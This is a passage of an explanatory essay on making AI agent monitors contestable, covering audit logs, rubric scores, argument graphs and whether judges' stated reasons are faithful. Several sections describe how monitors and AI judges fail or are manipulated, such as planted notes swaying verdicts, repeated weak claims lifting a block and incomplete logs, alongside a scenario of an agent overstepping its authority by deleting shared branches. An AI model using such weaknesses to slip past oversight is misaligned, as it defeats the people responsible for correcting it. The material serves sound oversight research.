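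A genuine quotation may not support the finding. The monitor can quote "clean up old branches" accurately, but those words don't show that the user meant only her own branches. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of references in AI answers, found that an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the check could not evaluate whether a real source supported the claim it was cited for.

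Quotations can also mislead by omission. Suppose the user had written earlier in the session that the shared branches were a mess. A monitor could leave out that message and still pass every automatic check. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that list evidence on both sides of a claim and then return a one-sided verdict, even though their instructions allow a neutral one. A record should therefore include the strongest passage against the finding, and a reviewer should read the messages around each quotation.

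Few studies measure how accurately AI judges link their findings to passages in an agent's transcript. The closest measurement is in *EG-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents that uses an AI judge to decide whether the material an agent retrieved supports a claim, and which passage first did so. Human annotators checked 67 claims from ten searches. The judge was right about whether the claim had support 91% of the time, and right about the first supporting passage 94% of the time. With so few claims, the true value of the first figure could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. Finding a passage that states a fact is probably also easier than finding a message that implies permission.

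### When a log can support a finding

Even an accurate log may not contain enough information to settle the question in dispute. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026) proposes a test. A record *E* is enough to determine a yes-or-no finding *D* about specific events only if some procedure *f*, applied to *E*, gives the true answer in every case within scope. If two different histories would leave the same record but call for different answers, no such procedure exists.

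Janssen argues that a record needs two features to pass. It must label events with the relevant legal category, and it must show the relation between events that the answer depends on. Suppose one agent reads confidential documents about a merger, and another agent in the same firm sends messages to the trading desk. The firm permits both actions, so a plain list of permitted actions would not show whether confidential information reached the traders. To find out, an investigator needs a record that marks the documents as confidential and the desk as barred from receiving them, and that shows whether the messages drew on the documents.

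Janssen applies the same analysis to whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human could intervene, and whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it. The branch case concerns authority. An entry reading "delete, 10:42, blocked" does not show whether the user had authorised the deletion. To show that, the record would have to mark the branches as shared and link the command to a message that gave permission and that nobody had since withdrawn.

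Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A record can have both and still be false or incomplete. Even the claim of necessity is close to true by definition, because Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks this information. Janssen also concedes that the criterion may be trivial if real logs already contain it. Janssen has designed an experiment that could show whether the criterion matters in practice, but has not yet run it. It would give three panels of experts successively richer records of the same cases.

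A dispute can also be about a claim that covers many actions, such as a company's claim that its monitor reviews every deletion on the shared server. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) would require the company to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a conclusion. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. A single deletion in the Git server's log with no matching verdict in the monitor's log contradicts the claim, provided the monitor's log is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that no deletion went unrecorded.

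When a necessary record is missing, the auditor reports the claim as undecidable and names the record that would have settled it. This option would also help in individual appeals. If the company has lost the session log, a reviewer who can only answer "right" or "wrong" may let the block stand. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the record doesn't settle a claim. For a monitor, the company is the obvious candidate, since it decides which records to keep.

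### What a claim about a monitor should state

A company may answer a challenge by citing its monitor's overall accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., November 2026) proposes a standard for such claims when they involve a model's written reasoning. Each claim would come with a short "licensing statement" that names the property claimed and the material the researchers had access to, which might be the model's internal activations, its raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning or an explanation written for users. The statement would also set out the chain of evidence from the model's computation to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict, marking each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed only if every link it needs is supported, conditional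 if some are assumed, and ruled out if any is unsupported.

In their first case study, three language models looked for security flaws in code, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses. The jury often graded wrongly, even though it saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 test cases from the smallest model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that humans had graded as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory. All the jurors accepted this, although the functions stop at the same null character, so no overflow can occur.

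The material was not too hard to grade, since two humans working on the DeepSeek-14B analyses reached a kappa of 0.56 with each other. The jury reached only about 0.15 with either. There was some evidence that the reasoning reflected the model's computation. Suppressing a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. When the jury had to quote code for every precondition of a flaw, it called almost no analysis correct, so the requirement changed the kind of mistake it made without making it reliable.

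In the second study, the researchers took 398 factual questions and added a statement that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose the endorsed answer 112 times. A monitor then correctly classified all 22 selected cases, in half of which the expert's endorsement had swayed the model. But a rule based only on the final answer would have done the same, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped. Seven attempts to locate a compact mechanism inside the model failed. Li and colleagues would allow the monitor to be used to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but would not allow the reasoning to be shown to people as an account of how the model reached its answer.

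A similar statement for the Claude Code monitor, as first described, would include what it looks for (dangerous actions), what it reads (the user's messages and the agent's commands), and its false negative rate (17%, estimated from 52 actions). This would help an employer decide whether to rely on the monitor, but it would not help the user much with her blocked deletion, since a monitor with good overall figures can still be wrong about most of its blocks.

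### Tampering, privacy and volume

The company that keeps the record may have a reason to change it. A hash chain is the usual protection. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks all the later links. This takes little computing power. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a test in which a single processor core could record about 44,600 hash-chained events a second, although this took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

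A hash chain protects only the entries that were recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao gives the example of a signed log that passes every check but lists three emails when the mail server delivered four. Zhao also reports a test by Dai and colleagues (2026) with 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

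An independent log is harder to find for a blocked action than for a permitted one. The Git server records deletions that go ahead, so its log can reveal a deletion that the monitor missed or failed to log, but it has no record of blocked commands because they never reach it. For blocks, the best second record is probably the refusal message that the agent received, stored on the user's machine.

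The records take far more space than the proofs. If a full record took 50 kilobytes, the 483 blocks in the earlier example would need about 24 megabytes, while full records for all 100,000 actions would need 5 gigabytes. To save space, a company could keep full records of blocks and of irreversible actions that the monitor allowed, and short records of the rest. If it kept full records only of blocks, the colleague would have nothing to cite when he objects to a deletion that the monitor allowed.

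Full records also collect private material, such as passwords in commands, personal data in files and colleagues' remarks in a chat. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes a complete log an attractive target for attackers. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the log's keeper disclose one event at a time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system whose operator can later erase the encrypted contents without breaking the hash chain. Nobody can then check a quotation against the original, so the operator should not erase the contents until the appeal deadline has passed.

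A reviewer with five minutes for each block cannot read a whole session. Surapani and colleagues point out that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them mechanically, and long records could have the same effect on reviewers. A short selection may be enough in most cases. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of a judge's recall, but they selected the parts closest to the claims under review rather than letting the judge choose. A monitor that picks the passages for its own record will tend to leave out whatever it overlooked, so a separate program should pick them, and the reviewer should be able to search the rest of the log.

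## How to split a score into parts that can be disputed

An evidence record that holds only a risk score of 0.83 and the word "blocked" gives the user nothing specific to dispute. If the monitor instead answers several narrow questions, called criteria, and a fixed formula turns the answers into the score, she can pick out the answer she thinks is wrong and work out whether correcting it would lift the block. A rubric is a list of criteria with a weight for each.

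### The standard formula

AI developers already use rubrics to grade model answers during training. The usual formula, which appears in Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), divides the weight of the criteria that hold by the total weight:

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. In training, most criteria describe a good answer. A monitor can instead use criteria that describe warning signs and block an action when *S* is above a threshold.

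Suppose the monitor in the branch case has four criteria, with weights invented for this example, and a threshold of 0.6. Three criteria hold, and their weights add up to 10 out of a total of 12. The score is therefore 0.83, so the monitor blocks the deletion.

| Criterion | Weight | Finding | Score if only this finding changes | Verdict then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 4 | Yes | 6/12 = 0.50 | Allow |
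| Outside what the user authorised | 4 | Yes | 6/12 = 0.50 | Allow |
| Affects other people's work | 2 | Yes | 8/12 = 0.67 | Block |
| Skips a safety check | 2 | No | 12/12 = 1.00 | Block |

The score is a weighted share of warning signs, not the probability that the user did not authorise the deletion. Its threshold of 0.6 therefore does not conflict with the 0.1 threshold that earlier examples applied to that probability.

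A criterion is pivotal if reversing it alone would change the verdict. For a block, a "yes" finding is pivotal if its weight is at least the total weight times the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold, which here is 12 × (0.83 − 0.6), or 2.8. The user can therefore overturn the block by producing the message in which she named the remote branches, or by showing that the server keeps deleted branches for a month. Proving that nobody else had worked on the branches would not change the verdict. If the record marks the pivotal criteria, much as a lender names its main reasons for refusing credit, both she and the reviewer know which evidence matters.

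Whether a criterion is pivotal depends on the other findings. Once the user overturns the finding on authorisation, the score falls to 0.50 and "skips a safety check" becomes pivotal. If the colleague whose branch is on the list then shows that the agent never looked for unmerged work, the score returns to 0.67 and the action is blocked again. The company should recheck which criteria are pivotal after every successful challenge.

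The way a company writes its rubric can also hide a pivotal criterion. Suppose it replaces "outside what the user authorised" with two criteria of weight 2, "she did not name the branches" and "she did not mention the server". Reversing either one leaves the score at 8/12, so neither is pivotal, even though a single message could refute both. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem in training. When they removed one criterion, its near-duplicates kept rewarding the same behaviour. They used a program to group criteria with similar wording. A monitor's record could use such groups to show which findings would be overturned together.

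Adding an irrelevant criterion can change the verdict too. If the company adds "sends data outside the company" with a weight of 5, and the finding is "no", the score falls to 10/17, or 0.59, and the deletion goes through.

Mitigating facts, such as the existence of a backup, need a negative weight, and researchers handle negative weights differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives credit when a negative criterion is absent and counts its weight in the total. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) subtracts the weight when the criterion holds and leaves it out of the total. Suppose the other criteria earn 10 of 12 points and a backup exists, with a weight of −3. The first formula gives 10/15, or 0.67, and the second gives 7/12, or 0.58. With the same threshold, the monitor would block the deletion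 under the first formula and allow it under the second, so the record has to include the formula.

### Other ways to combine the findings

In a weighted sum, a good finding on one criterion can offset a bad one on another. That is unacceptable for some dangers, which need a hard rule such as the Claude Code monitor's ban on sending secrets outside. A monitor with several hard rules blocks an action if any of them applies.

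A second alternative is for the monitor to give each criterion its own risk score between 0 and 1 and use the highest as the score for the action. If the deletion scores 0.9 for irreversibility, 0.7 for lack of authorisation and 0.5 for its effect on others, its overall score is 0.9. Refuting the first finding lowers the overall score only to 0.7, which is still above 0.6.

A staged check goes through the questions in order and stops once an answer determines the verdict. A monitor might first check whether the action is reversible and, if so, allow it. If not, it would check whether the user authorised the action, then allow it if they did and block it if they didn't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, mentions a system by Dineen and colleagues that generates staged evaluations from written principles.

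| Rule | What the user must show to lift a block | What the colleague must show to overturn a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Enough findings are wrong to bring the score down to the threshold | Enough further warning signs hold to push the score above it |
| Any hard rule blocks | Every rule that the monitor applied was the wrong one to apply | One hard rule applies |
| Highest score wins | Every score above the threshold is too high | One score should be above the threshold |
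| Staged checks | One of the stages that led to the block is wrong | The stage that released the action is wrong, and the later stages would have blocked it |

If all four criteria in the branch case were hard rules, the user would have to overturn three findings to change the verdict. Under the staged checks, overturning either finding would be enough. Hard rules are easier for the colleague, who needs only one fact to show that a rule was broken. Under the staged checks, if the first stage released the deletion, nobody has judged the later stages, so the record contains no findings for him to cite. Hard rules are therefore best kept for actions that are much worse to wrongly allow than to wrongly block.

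Some monitors report parts that do not affect the verdict. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tests a judge on 5,219 records of agent behaviour. The judge answers four questions about each record, covering overall risk, authorisation, intrinsic safety and severity, but only the overall risk score determines whether it flags the agent. A user could prove that the answer on authorisation was wrong and the flag would remain. This design is reasonable for a fast detector, but its operator should not present the other three answers as grounds for the flag that a user can contest.

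### How errors accumulate

Splitting a score also creates more places for a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models, criterion by criterion, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The best judges matched the panel on 92% to 93% of criteria, and the weaker ones on 62% to 83%. If a judge decides each of ten criteria correctly 92% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten findings are correct is

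0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

At 83%, the chance falls to 16%. Even the higher figure may be optimistic, because it measures agreement with a panel of other models. Those models scored only about 80 out of 100 when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human graders.

Anyone who examines a verdict with ten criteria will therefore discover at least one wrong finding more often than not. To get the verdict reversed, a challenger must show an error that matters to the outcome, for the same reason that Freiesleben and colleagues do not accept an error about a neighbouring case as a ground for reversal.

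Many errors don't matter. Suppose the ten criteria have equal weight and the threshold is again 0.6, so the monitor needs seven "yes" findings to block. The chance that it correctly blocks depends on how many of the criteria truly hold:

| Criteria that truly hold | Chance that the monitor blocks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 9 | 97% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 7 | 63% |

When all ten criteria hold, the monitor can miss three and reach the right verdict. When only seven hold, which is the threshold, one miss releases the action unless a false "yes" on another criterion cancels it. The score is least dependable near the threshold, where a single criterion can change the verdict and challenges are most likely to succeed.

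The branch rubric has only four criteria, and two of them make up two thirds of the weight. With the same 92% accuracy, all four findings are right 72% of the time and the verdict is right 86% of the time. A monitor that answered one overall question with 92% accuracy would be right more often. Splitting the score improves accuracy only if the narrow questions are easier than the broad one, or if there are enough of them for errors to cancel.

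Other rules accumulate errors differently. If each of ten hard rules wrongly applies to 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, the monitor blocks almost 10% of harmless actions. A chain that blocks an action only when all four of its stages flag it is more likely to miss dangerous actions. If each stage flags 92% of dangerous actions, again independently, the chain blocks only 72% of them.

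### When the total is more reliable than its parts

Raters can agree on a total score while disagreeing on the criteria behind it, because independent errors partly cancel in a sum. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that the consistency of readers marking Korean essays, where 1 is perfect, was 0.821 for the total score but only 0.405 for creativity of content and 0.231 for natural phrasing. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) also finds that differences between raters on single criteria even out in the sum, for both human and machine ratings.

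Much of a total score's reliability can come from the easiest criteria. In the Korean study, language models' essays outscored students' by 18.35 points, and 44.7% of that gap came from two formal criteria on which essays scored near the maximum. The total was therefore weak evidence about creativity. Similarly, if someone challenges the finding on authorisation, the company needs consistency figures for that criterion, because consistent total scores don't show that the authorisation scores are consistent.

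An AI judge's accuracy varies a great deal between criteria. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, compared an AI judge with human annotators. The judge made no errors about whether the agent had made a particular tap or swipe, but it was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions of meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. In the branch case, a program could largely settle whether the agent skipped a check, but whether the user authorised the deletion is a question of meaning, and the verdict depends on it.

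People disagree about authorisation too. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Five human annotators were unanimous on only 68 of 100 agent transcripts, and the AI judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Most of the judge's disagreements with the majority were on transcripts that split the annotators. In a second sample, however, only 36 of the 50 transcripts the judge had flagged contained real violations. A reviewer should therefore check a "yes" on this criterion first.

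The judge in ScopeBench also has to name the action that broke the limits, which makes its findings easier to dispute. In 70 of the 74 transcripts that most annotators considered violations, at least three of the five annotators had independently marked one of the actions the judge named.

A criterion's importance has only a modest effect on how often judges agree about it. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two AI judges on 2,793 findings about research reports. The judges agreed on 78.5% of findings overall, 74.2% for the least important criteria and about 81% for the rest. They agreed least about the best of the three systems under review, presumably because its failures were less obvious. A monitor faces the same difficulty with a skilled agent whose actions are nearly all sensible.

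Badly written criteria cause some of these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a model with meeting a criterion and the whole panel disagreed. In about a third, the criterion joined two requirements with "and", and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. A criterion such as "irreversibly deletes other people's work without permission" can lead to the same mistake. The user also can't tell which of its three conditions she has to refute.

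### One call for each criterion

The calculations above assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one model answers every question in a single call, because its initial judgement can affect all the answers. Zhang and colleagues compared single calls with separate calls for each criterion, using two judges on medical and scientific answers. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge answer "yes" more often, especially to criteria near the beginning and middle of the list.

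*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect when judges checked whether answers had followed instructions. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the answers the same way and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. GPT-4o's agreement with human experts was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with one call, where it too leaned heavily towards "yes". In both studies a "yes" usually counted in favour of the answer, so the results don't show whether a monitor whose criteria describe dangers would become too lenient or too strict.

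Scoring each criterion in a separate call lets someone dispute one finding without reopening the others, since a mistake about authorisation cannot have influenced the finding on irreversibility. Separate calls cost more, because a monitor with ten criteria makes ten calls for every action. A company could use a single call for routine monitoring and, when someone contests a verdict, rerun the criteria that decided it separately. If the original findings came from one call, a successful challenge to one of them is a reason to re-examine the others.

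### Split scores compared with overall scores

The usual argument for splitting a score is that narrow questions are easier to answer. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, adds that an overall score hides the reasoning behind it and needs a strong judge to weigh everything at once. The experimental evidence is mixed.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant positive result for agents. A model compared successful and failed attempts at the same computer task, using 200 agent transcripts. When it judged by any one of three criteria, it gave the successful attempt the higher score 75.2% to 76.4% of the time. Averaging all three raised this to 78.3%. Some of that gain may come from averaging three evaluations rather than from splitting the score, since repeating one evaluation 16 times also raised accuracy, from 74.7%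 to 77.4%.

Huynh and colleagues found that splitting a score into criteria did not consistently improve agreement with human raters. They tested GPT-4o and a Llama model on three sets of student essays and on the instruction-following task. On the essays with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall score had a tau of 0.437, while four of the five separate criteria did better, at 0.452 to 0.497. On a set with a simpler rubric, the overall score reached 0.695, and none of the four separate criteria exceeded 0.673. The overall score also did better on instruction-following, at 0.536 compared with 0.464 for the split score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the split score was the share of "yes" answers, which ignored how much each requirement mattered.

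In that study, the same experts scored the instruction-following answers both overall and criterion by criterion, and the two sets of scores agreed only at 0.534. A rubric can therefore produce a different ranking from an expert's overall judgment even when that expert fills it in. When a company replaces a general standard with a list of criteria, it partly changes the standard, and people affected may want to contest the list.

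A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it splits up the answer or the reference text. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked four models whether an answer was fully supported by a reference text, and counted a correct but incomplete answer as only partly supported. On one dataset, ASQA, judges that checked each claim in the answer separately were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than judges that used an overall rubric. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking the claims one by one doesn't reveal what is missing. When three of the models instead split up the reference and checked whether the answer covered each point, they were 12 to 21 points more accurate than with the overall rubric, but had to process 28% to 29% more text.

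Zhang created the incomplete answers in that test artificially, from half of the reference answers. In a small sample that Zhang labelled by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, breaking up the answer instead did slightly better than the overall rubric. It also did at least as well as the rubric for every model on a dataset of common misconceptions, where the task was to spot a contradiction.

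A monitor should split the rule into its requirements as well as the action into its steps. If it only checks the agent's commands one at a time, it may find each one acceptable and miss that the agent never made a backup. A list of what the rule requires before a deletion would include the backup.

Clearer wording doesn't guarantee better findings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that splits a rubric into small criteria, finds the ones on which five AI judges disagree most, and rewrites only those. After the rewrite, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with humans.

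Comparing a model's scores with human ratings can support using it for some criteria and rule it out for others. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* examined 103 criteria for students' answers in economics and medical education. For 91 of them, replacing one human rater with a language model did not lower agreement among the raters. The paper recommends checking models against human ratings for each task and criterion before use, and describes human review as still necessary. A company could check its monitor the same way and mark the criteria that fail, so reviewers know which findings to trust least.

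These results give a company little reason to expect that splitting a score will make it much more accurate. The stronger reason to split it is that a user can dispute a finding on authorisation more easily than a bare 0.83. A company worried about losing accuracy could also run an overall judgment alongside the rubric and send the case to a person when the two disagree.

### Argument graphs

A challenger can add new claims to an argument graph, whereas a rubric only allows new facts that bear on its fixed list of questions. The graph starts with a claim to decide, such as "this deletion should stay blocked", and links it to claims that support or attack it. Those claims can be supported or attacked in the same way. Each claim has a base score between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the scores, starting from the outermost claims, to calculate the final strength of the verdict.

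In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) built such graphs with language models. They prompt the model for an argument for a claim and an argument against it, then prompt it again to rate how convincing each argument is. These ratings are the base scores. An ordinary program then computes the verdict from the graph using a rule that anyone can check. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious counterargument a score of 0.9. When a user lowered that score to 0.5, the system accepted the claim.

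The formula is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), from Rago, Toni and colleagues' *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016). It first combines all the attackers of a claim into one number, *v*ₐ, and all its supporters into another, *v*ₛ. For claims with strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined strength is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ)

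or 0 if there are none. The second step moves the claim's base score, *v*₀, towards 0 or 1, depending on which side is stronger:

strength = *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if *v*ₐ ≥ *v*ₛ

strength = *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if *v*ₛ > *v*ₐ

Suppose the claim that the deletion should stay blocked starts with a strength of 0.5, and the block stands if the claim's final strength is above 0.5. The monitor supports the claim with the argument "the user never said which branches she meant", which has a strength of 0.8. The argument against the claim is "the user asked for a clean-up", which has a strength of 0.4. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the block stands.

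The user now adds an attacking claim, "an earlier message names the remote branches", which scores 0.9. The two attacking claims have a combined strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94. The block's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.8) = 0.43, so the deletion can go ahead.

She could instead aim the new claim at the monitor's argument, which it directly contradicts. That argument then falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and the strength of the block drops further, to 0.34. The choice of target can decide the case when her evidence is weaker. If her claim scores 0.6, the block stays in place with a strength of 0.52 when she aims the claim at the verdict, but is lifted when she aims it at the monitor's argument, because its strength falls to 0.46. A user who doesn't know the formula could lose by aiming good evidence at the wrong target, so the system or a reviewer should help her choose.

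Freedman and colleagues prove that, in these graphs under DF-QuAD, adding a claim that favours the verdict or raising its base score never weakens the verdict, and doing the same for a claim against the verdict never strengthens it. A user who argues with an ordinary chatbot can't predict the effect of an objection in this way. But a good objection may still change nothing. *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, by Rago, Čyras and Toni, shows that one claim with a strength of 1 brings its whole side to the maximum, after which further claims on that side have no effect. A company should therefore not let the monitor give its own arguments a score of 1.

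The choice of formula affects how much a weak objection lowers a score. Rago and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to control the ventilation of a dining room. Letting the occupants control it had a strength of 0.950 until someone objected that careless users could cause losses. The objection reduced the strength to 0.675 under an older algorithm, but only to 0.850 under DF-QuAD. The older algorithm could produce a sudden drop even when the objection was very weak. In a monitor, this would make it easy to lift a block with trivial objections.

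Argument graphs can reduce accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested them on true and false claims from three sets of questions. On medical claims, GPT-4o was 85% accurate when asked directly. With a graph of one argument on each side, it was 83% accurate when it also supplied a base score for the claim itself, and 74% accurate when that score was set to a neutral 0.5. The more accurate version of the graph relies partly on a confidence score for which the model gives no reasons. A user can ask for a different number but has no argument to refute. For a contested block, a company may prefer to start at 0.5 and accept more errors in the first verdict, if a person reviews the result.

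Repeating a point can also change the formula's result. In the branch case, four extra attacking claims scored at only 0.3 each would reduce the block's strength to 0.47 and lift the block, even if all four made the same point in different words. Rago and colleagues note that users can work backwards from the result they want to the scores that would produce it, which they warn is undesirable where manipulation is a concern. An agent following planted instructions could work backwards in the same way. A company can limit the risk by merging claims that rest on the same evidence and by checking every quoted message against the log before the claim enters the graph.

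## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons a monitor gives may not have produced its verdict, although a user who disputes them assumes they did. A language model generates both its verdict and its explanation as text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches what determined the verdict. An explanation is faithful if it identifies the factors that produced the verdict.

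Suppose the monitor blocks the branch deletion because a comment in the repository warns against touching the server, but its explanation is that the user never said which branches she meant. She provides the message where she named them. The monitor blocks the command again, perhaps with a new explanation, because the comment is still there.

### Four properties of a reason

A stated reason can be true, support the verdict, have caused the verdict, and be worth acting on. Because it can have some of these properties without the others, each needs to be checked separately.

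| Property | Question about the reason "she never said which branches she meant" | Check |
|---|---|---|
| True | Did she leave this out? | Read her messages |
| Supports the verdict | If she did, does the rule call for a block? | Compare the reason with the rule |
| Caused the verdict | Did the omission lead the monitor to block? | Rerun the monitor on altered inputs |
| Acting on it changes the verdict | If she names the branches, will the command go through? | Make the change and run the monitor again |

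If two rules each forbid the deletion, both are real causes of the block, and satisfying only one of them changes nothing. It is also possible that she rewrites her request to name the branches, and the monitor allows it because the new message sounds more confident. In that case the advice worked, even though leaving out the names had not caused the block.

### Causes that the explanation leaves out

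Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to pick the better of two answers and give a short reason. They attached an invented label to each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet none of its reasons mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions and still shifted by 32 points. These are old models, and a short reason has little room for minor factors, but that doesn't explain leaving out a factor that shifted choices by 71 points.

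Judges that run their own checks can also be swayed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted notes into the material that such judges read. Notes asserting that a problem existed swayed them far more than notes asking them to check for one, and the effect grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". It was largest when the note was attributed to an expert. On four of five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes asserting success. If monitors behave the same way, a stray warning in a file is more likely to make them block an acceptable action than a stray reassurance is to make them allow an unacceptable one.

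In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models judge pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, with the authorship labels swapped. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the texts had stayed the same. Telling the judges to work through a list of criteria barely helped. The changes fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges first had to write notes with quoted passages, and then score from those notes alone without editing them.

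Tapwal and colleagues also found that misleading labels greatly changed the wording of explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. Their measure counts harmless rewording as well as changed reasons, so the reversed verdicts are better evidence. They tested only summaries and reported no margins of error.

### True reasons that leave a denial in place

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of decisions whose causes are known exactly. The decisions came from seven sets of written rules on access to computer systems and eligibility for US benefits. Twenty language models received a request, the rules and the decision, and explained why the rules denied the request.

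In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That reason is true, supports the denial and is one of the real causes, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be turned down again because of the home.

Let *x* be the request, *D* the rule system and *C* the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define what the person is asking for. Arunkumar V calls the explanation recourse-valid if

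*D*(*y*) = allow for some *y* that differs from *x* only in *C*

A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial. The explanation passes exactly when *C* includes at least one fact from every reason, so a single true reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven rule systems, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the denials that had two or more reasons. The exception was a policy modelled on GitHub, where the reasons all included the person's role, so changing the role removed them all.

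When a denial had several reasons, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 23% for the worst model to 99% for the best. The five most capable commercial models scored between 92% and 99%, but averaged 84% when a denial had four or more independent reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one real reason, 37% would still have left the person denied.

Three AI judges then rated samples of these explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings hardly separated explanations that worked from those that didn't. A working explanation had only a 0.56 to 0.62 chance of being rated higher than a failing one, where guessing would give 0.5. The failing explanations were usually true but incomplete, and the judges had been asked only whether the reasons were correct. When the judges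 were asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, that chance rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The test is still lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. When 13 models addressed the person directly, 37% to 95% of their explanations passed, depending on the model, but following the advice as written worked for 8% to 56%. Asking for every rule behind the denial helped most of the open models. Giving three small models the full list of reasons, computed from the rules, raised their average to 95%.

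Arunkumar V sampled possible cases evenly, so the rates don't show how often real applicants get useless explanations. The study also relied on a language model to extract the facts cited in each explanation, but in 95% of 200 checked cases this led to the same result as one author's hand labels.

The same applies to appeals, because correcting a false fact affects a rule in the same way as changing a true one. Suppose one hard rule forbids unauthorised deletions, another forbids deleting protected branches, and one of the three branches is on the protected list. If the monitor cites only the first rule, the user can prove that she authorised the deletion and still be blocked. The company should list every rule that was enough on its own to block the command. It can compute that list when fixed rules made the decision, but not when a language model weighed everything at once.

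### Correct flags with the wrong reason

A monitor can also be right to object but misidentify the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* includes a side study of Indian rooftop-solar regulation, in which models reviewed answers that cited clauses that had since been replaced. The models could see both the old and the new clause. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model objected to 62% of the faulty answers, and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model objected to 76%. The rates fell to 33% for Qwen and 24% for Gemma when the study counted only objections that the clause was no longer in force.

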